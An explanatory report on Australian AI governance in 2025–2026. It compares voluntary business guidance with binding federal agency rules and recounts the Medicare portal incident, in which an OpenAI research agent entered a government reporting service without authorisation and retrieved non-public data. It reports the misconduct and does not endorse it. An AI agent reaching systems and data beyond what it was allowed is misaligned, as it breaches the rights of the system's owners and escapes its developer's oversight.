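The newest detailed figures come from an online self-assessment tool that the centre sponsored. Nearly 250 organisations completed it, with an average score of 44 out of 100, according to Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net*. They did better on leadership than on controls for systems already in use:

| Practice | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
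| Engaging business leaders on responsible AI | 53% |
| AI risk or governance committee | 45% |
| Tools to help reduce bias | 36% |
| Reviewing training data and algorithms for bias | 32% |
| Redress for members of the public harmed by AI | 21% |
| Robust checks for unintended effects and declining performance after launch | 20% |
| Oversight suited to self-learning or autonomous systems | 17% |

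Organisations chose to take this assessment, so they may be more interested in responsible AI than most. Fifth Quadrant considers the average score of 44 a fair national reading because its 2025 index averaged 43 when scored the same way. The *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (Fifth Quadrant, 2025) surveyed 418 AI decision-makers at organisations that had at least 20 staff and were using or introducing AI. Neither average covers businesses without AI. The two samples may also differ more than their averages suggest, because 21% of the self-assessed organisations reached the top category, compared with the 12% originally reported for the index.

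The 2025 index also found that 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI, but only 29% had put the relevant practices in place. Fieldwork ended in May 2025, five months before the new guidance came out, so the index does not measure the guidance's effect.

The centre's monthly survey covers at least 400 small and medium enterprises each time. *AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026) reports that 43% of them used AI to some extent between December 2025 and February 2026. About half of those users checked AI outputs before they could affect customers, but far fewer told customers about AI or gave them a formal way to complain. In *Getting the foundations right for responsible AI in small businesses*, Vido (2026) cited a survey by the accounting software company MYOB in which 85% of small and medium enterprises had no formal AI policy. Many of these firms may not use AI at all,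 which makes the figure less alarming.

None of these surveys compares firms that follow the guidance with similar firms that don't, so the guidance's effect is unknown. The results suggest that firms are more likely to adopt measures that protect themselves than measures that help outsiders. For example, checking a chatbot's answers saves a business from embarrassment, while a complaints process costs money and mainly benefits other people.

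### The argument over leaving it voluntary

The case for voluntary guidance is strongest for small firms. In the centre's survey, 19% of small and medium enterprises didn't know how to use AI in their business, and a short list of first steps is more useful to them than a new statute. A café that uses AI to write its menu doesn't need a formal compliance system. The industry department argued that uncertainty about liability slows responsible adoption, and that explaining how existing laws apply would help. Guidance is also easier to revise than legislation.

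These arguments are much weaker for a bank that assesses loans or a company that sells hiring software. Such firms can afford a risk assessment, and their mistakes can seriously harm people who never chose to deal with AI. The 2024 proposal targeted high-risk settings and general-purpose models, so the government could have imposed duties there without imposing any on the café.

Critics of the plan focused on this gap. Legal academics Goldenfein and colleagues called the decision "a major reversal". Nicholas Davis of the University of Technology Sydney welcomed the plan's language but warned that Australians could remain exposed to harm without reform, according to Michael West Media's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*. The government later also scrapped its proposal for an advisory body of AI experts, according to *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* (Bello y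 Villarino and Fraser, 2026).

The government is right that existing laws cover many of the harms, but those laws often depend on someone noticing the harm and acting on it. A job applicant rejected by a biased system may have a good discrimination claim and never find out. The mandatory guardrails would instead have required the employer and the developer to manage the risks and keep records. The privacy rules on automated decisions that start on 10 December will close a small part of the gap, but they won't require anyone to test a hiring tool for bias before using it.

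## Where the business guidance and the government rules meet

The National AI Centre (NAIC) and the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) want much the same from an organisation that uses AI, although only the DTA can require it. The organisation should put someone in charge, check the risks and keep track of its systems.

The table matches the National AI Centre's six practices, by subject, with the DTA policy and the cornerstones of the national framework. Only the items marked "mandatory" are binding, and only on federal agencies.

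| NAIC practice (voluntary) | Closest part of the DTA policy | Closest framework cornerstone (not binding) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide who is accountable | Accountable officials: mandatory now. Owner for each in-scope use: mandatory from 15 December 2026 | Governance |
| 2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly | Impact assessment, and a way for the public to report safety concerns: mandatory from 15 December 2026 | Risk-based approach |
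| 3. Measure and manage risks | Impact assessment and incident process: mandatory from 15 December 2026 | Risk-based approach |
| 4. Share essential information | Transparency statement: mandatory now. Internal register: mandatory from 15 December 2026 | Governance, procurement |
| 5. Test and monitor | Monitoring of in-scope uses: mandatory from 15 December 2026. Technical standard: recommended | Data governance, standards |
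| 6. Maintain human control | Staff training: mandatory from 15 December 2026. No separate rule on human override | Governance |

The table leaves out the strategic position on AI adoption, which agencies already need, because its purpose is to encourage the use of AI.

The voluntary guidance is more demanding than the binding rules in some places. The NAIC advises a business to register all its AI systems, including AI inside other software, while an agency must register only its in-scope uses. The NAIC also advises every organisation to ensure a person can pause or override its AI. The DTA has no such general rule, although an agency must assess any AI that could significantly affect the public without human review.

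### Few links between the documents

The Digital Transformation Agency designed its policy to "complement and strengthen – not duplicate" existing frameworks and laws, and tells agencies to apply it alongside them. It lists related frameworks in an appendix, noting that the list is not exhaustive. The eight entries under the AI heading include the AI Ethics Principles, the technical standard and a set of model contract clauses. They don't include the NAIC's guidance, the Voluntary AI Safety Standard that it replaced, or the national framework, which came out before the other two.

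The 2024 standard still appears in the crosswalk at the end of the NAIC's longer guidance. In Katy Gallagher's *New policy for the use of AI in government* (2024), the industry minister, Ed Husic, placed the DTA policy alongside "mandatory guardrails and voluntary industry safety measures". The government later abandoned the mandatory guardrails, so anyone who relies on that release today will wrongly expect businesses to be subject to them.

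Even specialists can confuse the business guidance with the government rules. MLex's *New guidance to help businesses adopt AI responsibly, Australian government says* (2025) summarised the NAIC's newly launched guidance as advice for "agencies" to follow the six practices, although the centre wrote them mainly for business.

The guidance and the rules meet in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which houses the NAIC. The department must follow the DTA policy because it is a non-corporate Commonwealth entity. In its *Artificial intelligence transparency statement*, the department says its approach aligns with both the policy and the NAIC's guidance. It added more than 5,700 characters to that statement in August 2026, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Industry, Science and Resources*. The NAIC makes the same commitment in its own *AI transparency statement*.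 The centre's staff must therefore follow the DTA's rules, and they have chosen to follow their own guidance as well. To comply fully with both, the department would have to register every AI system it has.

### One product, two customers

Suppose a software firm sells the same document-sorting assistant to a bank and a federal department. The bank uses it on payslips and statements submitted with home-loan applications, while the department uses it on medical certificates and forms submitted with claims for a payment. In both cases, the tool processes personal information and a staff member makes the final decision.

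The department's use is in scope under the Digital Transformation Agency's rules because the tool handles personal data by design. The department will therefore have to assess a new tool before deploying it and an existing tool by 30 April 2027. The agency's *Standard for accountability* makes a named owner accountable for the assessment and for monitoring the tool afterwards. The owner can delegate the work, and the department can split the role between its business and technology areas.

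The department must then enter the tool in its register. The entry describes what the tool does, names any underlying product, and gives the risk ratings before and after safeguards. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) will see the entry, but the public may learn much less, because the DTA doesn't require agencies to list individual uses in their transparency statements. A claimant could read that the department uses AI to process documents without ever learning which product sorted theirs.

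If the assistant misfiles a medical certificate and the department refuses the claim as a result, the department is responsible for the refusal. The claimant can challenge it through the usual routes for reviewing a government decision. The department can't pass that responsibility to the supplier, although it may have a separate claim against the supplier under their contract.

The NAIC recommends that the bank assess the assistant, record it in a register and tell customers about the AI, but the bank can decline to do any of this. It does have to satisfy the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers. Claims Journal (2026) reported that APRA found boards relying too much on vendors' presentations and summaries without examining the risks. APRA also called for credible fall-back processes wherever AI supports critical operations. Boards should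 know enough about AI to challenge management, and should oversee an AI strategy that fits the risks the company is willing to take, according to AICD's *Government bodies and regulators sound warnings on developments in Artificial Intelligence*. A bank that bought the assistant based on a sales demonstration would have trouble meeting those expectations. But they cover how the bank manages AI as a whole and don't include a set assessment form for each tool.

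If the bank keeps a register, no central body collects it. An applicant whose payslip goes missing has to rely on the bank's complaints process and on general law. The privacy rules that begin on 10 December could require both customers to disclose something about the tool, depending on how much its sorting shapes the final decision.

### How government requirements reach suppliers

The DTA policy binds the department but not the firm that sold it the assistant, so the department has to pass the policy's requirements on through the contract. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, for example, the department may need to check its impact assessment again, but it may not know about the change unless the supplier tells it. The DTA suggests that agencies use contracts to get information about updates.

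The DTA's AI model clauses give agencies ready-made wording for this kind of contract. A clause binds a supplier only once both sides sign a contract that includes it. The agency then has a contractual right to what the clause promises, and the supplier can be liable for failing to deliver it.

The policy's mandatory requirements don't oblige agencies to use the clauses. The Digital Transformation Agency also "strongly" recommends, but does not require, its step-by-step guidance on the risks of buying AI. According to Real Safety's *New Australian Public Service AI Plan* (2025), AI-related changes to the Commonwealth Contracting Suite, the government's standard contract documents, were still pending in late 2025. How far the government's AI rules apply to a supplier therefore depends partly on how well each agency negotiates.

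For every in-scope use, an agency must record in the register whether it has applied the technical standard fully, partially or not at all. To record "fully" for a purchased product, it will need evidence from the supplier. Suppliers could therefore have to meet the standard to sell to government, even though it is only a recommendation.

The bank may benefit too, because once the firm has prepared test results and a description of the tool's limits for the department, it can easily give the bank a copy. For a product sold to both sectors, government purchasing could improve the bank's information more than the voluntary guidance does.

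### The Medicare portal incident

The policy and the guidance mostly concern organisations that choose to build or use AI. In June 2026, Services Australia had to deal with an AI system it had not chosen. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered the agency's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service without authorisation and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

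Documents tabled in Parliament show that officials were slow to learn of the incident, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent entered the site early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia until 10 September. It used an address for cyber security tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message the next day. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the government's cyber security coordinator found out nine days after the original email.

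The Digital Transformation Agency's policy did not cover this event. The agency defines an AI incident as harm from the development, use or malfunction of AI "by, or under the direction of, an Australian Government agency". Services Australia was not using or directing the agent, so it had nothing to assess or register. The national framework did not apply either, because it covers AI that governments build or buy.

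The NAIC's guidance was more relevant, because it includes advice on testing models for hacking ability and on reporting serious incidents. If OpenAI had followed the reporting advice, the government might have heard about the incident in August, but OpenAI had no duty to do so. Even a strict reporting rule might not have informed the government any earlier, because OpenAI found the incident in a later review of its records.

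Five months after OpenAI's breach, it was still unclear whether the company had broken any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

The government's first response came through its security rules, which deal with outside threats to agencies. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* warns agencies that frontier AI makes known vulnerabilities and old systems more dangerous. GovTechReview's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* reports that the Department of Home Affairs issued a mandatory direction under that framework after the incident. In late September the government ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

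Those measures make agencies harder to break into, whatever the source of the attack. They don't require an AI company to control its agents or to disclose promptly when it loses control of one. A broader DTA policy wouldn't either, because an agency can't assess a system it doesn't know exists.

### The rapid review

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a review of the government's preparedness and response. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, released on 24 September, covered reporting rules, how agencies share information, AI firms' obligations and whether existing penalties were adequate. PM&C worked with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. Neither the DTA nor the NAIC was on its list of partners, which suggests the government saw the incident as a security issue rather than an AI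 adoption issue.

On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It kept the report itself confidential, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Accepting the third recommendation does not commit the government to mandatory reporting, because the recommendation is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The review also suggested options for criminal law, including a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company could commit if its model caused harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm.

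### The planned regulator and standards

The government went further in its own announcement the same day. It plans an AI safety regulator and legislated standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists six duties. Companies would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
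- identify and reduce major risks from their models
- notify the government of cyber security incidents
- allow independent assessments of their models
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- adapt as the technology and the rules change.

These duties would fall on the developer, so they would address the main gap that the Medicare incident exposed. They would change little for the bank and its document-sorting assistant. The standards would cover the firm that sells the assistant only if it also developed frontier models. If it built the assistant on another company's frontier model, that company would have the duties.

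None of this is law yet. Mills (2026) expects the legislation in early 2027, though the title, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, could be read to mean that the duties already apply. The government has not set out the penalties.

| Body or measure | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Office of AI | Exists |
| AI Safety Institute | Exists and tests frontier models |
| The review's 18 recommendations | Accepted, with work under way |
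| AI safety regulator | Announced, awaiting legislation |
| Six duties for frontier AI companies | Announced, awaiting legislation |
| "Failure to prevent" offence | An option for criminal law reform |

The plan also depends on finding enough skilled people. The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would carry out the independent assessments. Information Age reported that Prins Ralson, the head of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the people able to test models and investigate incidents would come from.

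### Who coordinates the work

Calls for better coordination began before the Medicare incident. In March 2025, Parliament's audit committee recommended setting up a whole-of-government working group within 12 months to consider mandatory rules for public sector AI, according to the Department of the House of Representatives' *Audit Committee recommends whole of government framework for AI use* (2025).

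The main coordinating body is now the federal Office of AI, which is separate from the New South Wales office with a similar name. The government announced it in July 2026 to coordinate its wider AI policy and regulatory work, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). Bot Mutiny reported that the federal office also took part in the rapid review. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, argued that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the supply chain for frontier AI.

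The DTA has a narrower coordinating job, overseeing agencies' own use of AI. Each agency's accountable official must answer the DTA's requests for information and take part in cross-government forums, or send a delegate. The official must also tell the DTA about new high-risk uses, existing uses that the agency reassesses as high risk, and uses that are no longer high risk. The DTA wants these reports so it can track high-risk uses across government and help develop ways to reduce the risks.

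The NAIC's job also looks much the same as before. In August, a month after the government announced the Office of AI, the industry department still described the centre's role as supporting the practical adoption of AI. The November plans leave enforcement to the new regulator.

The government has not yet explained publicly how the Office of AI will share coordination with the DTA in the longer term, or whether the NAIC will revise its advice to developers to match the new standards. Federal agencies can't wait for those answers, because their next deadline under the DTA policy is 15 December, before the government expects to have its legislation ready.
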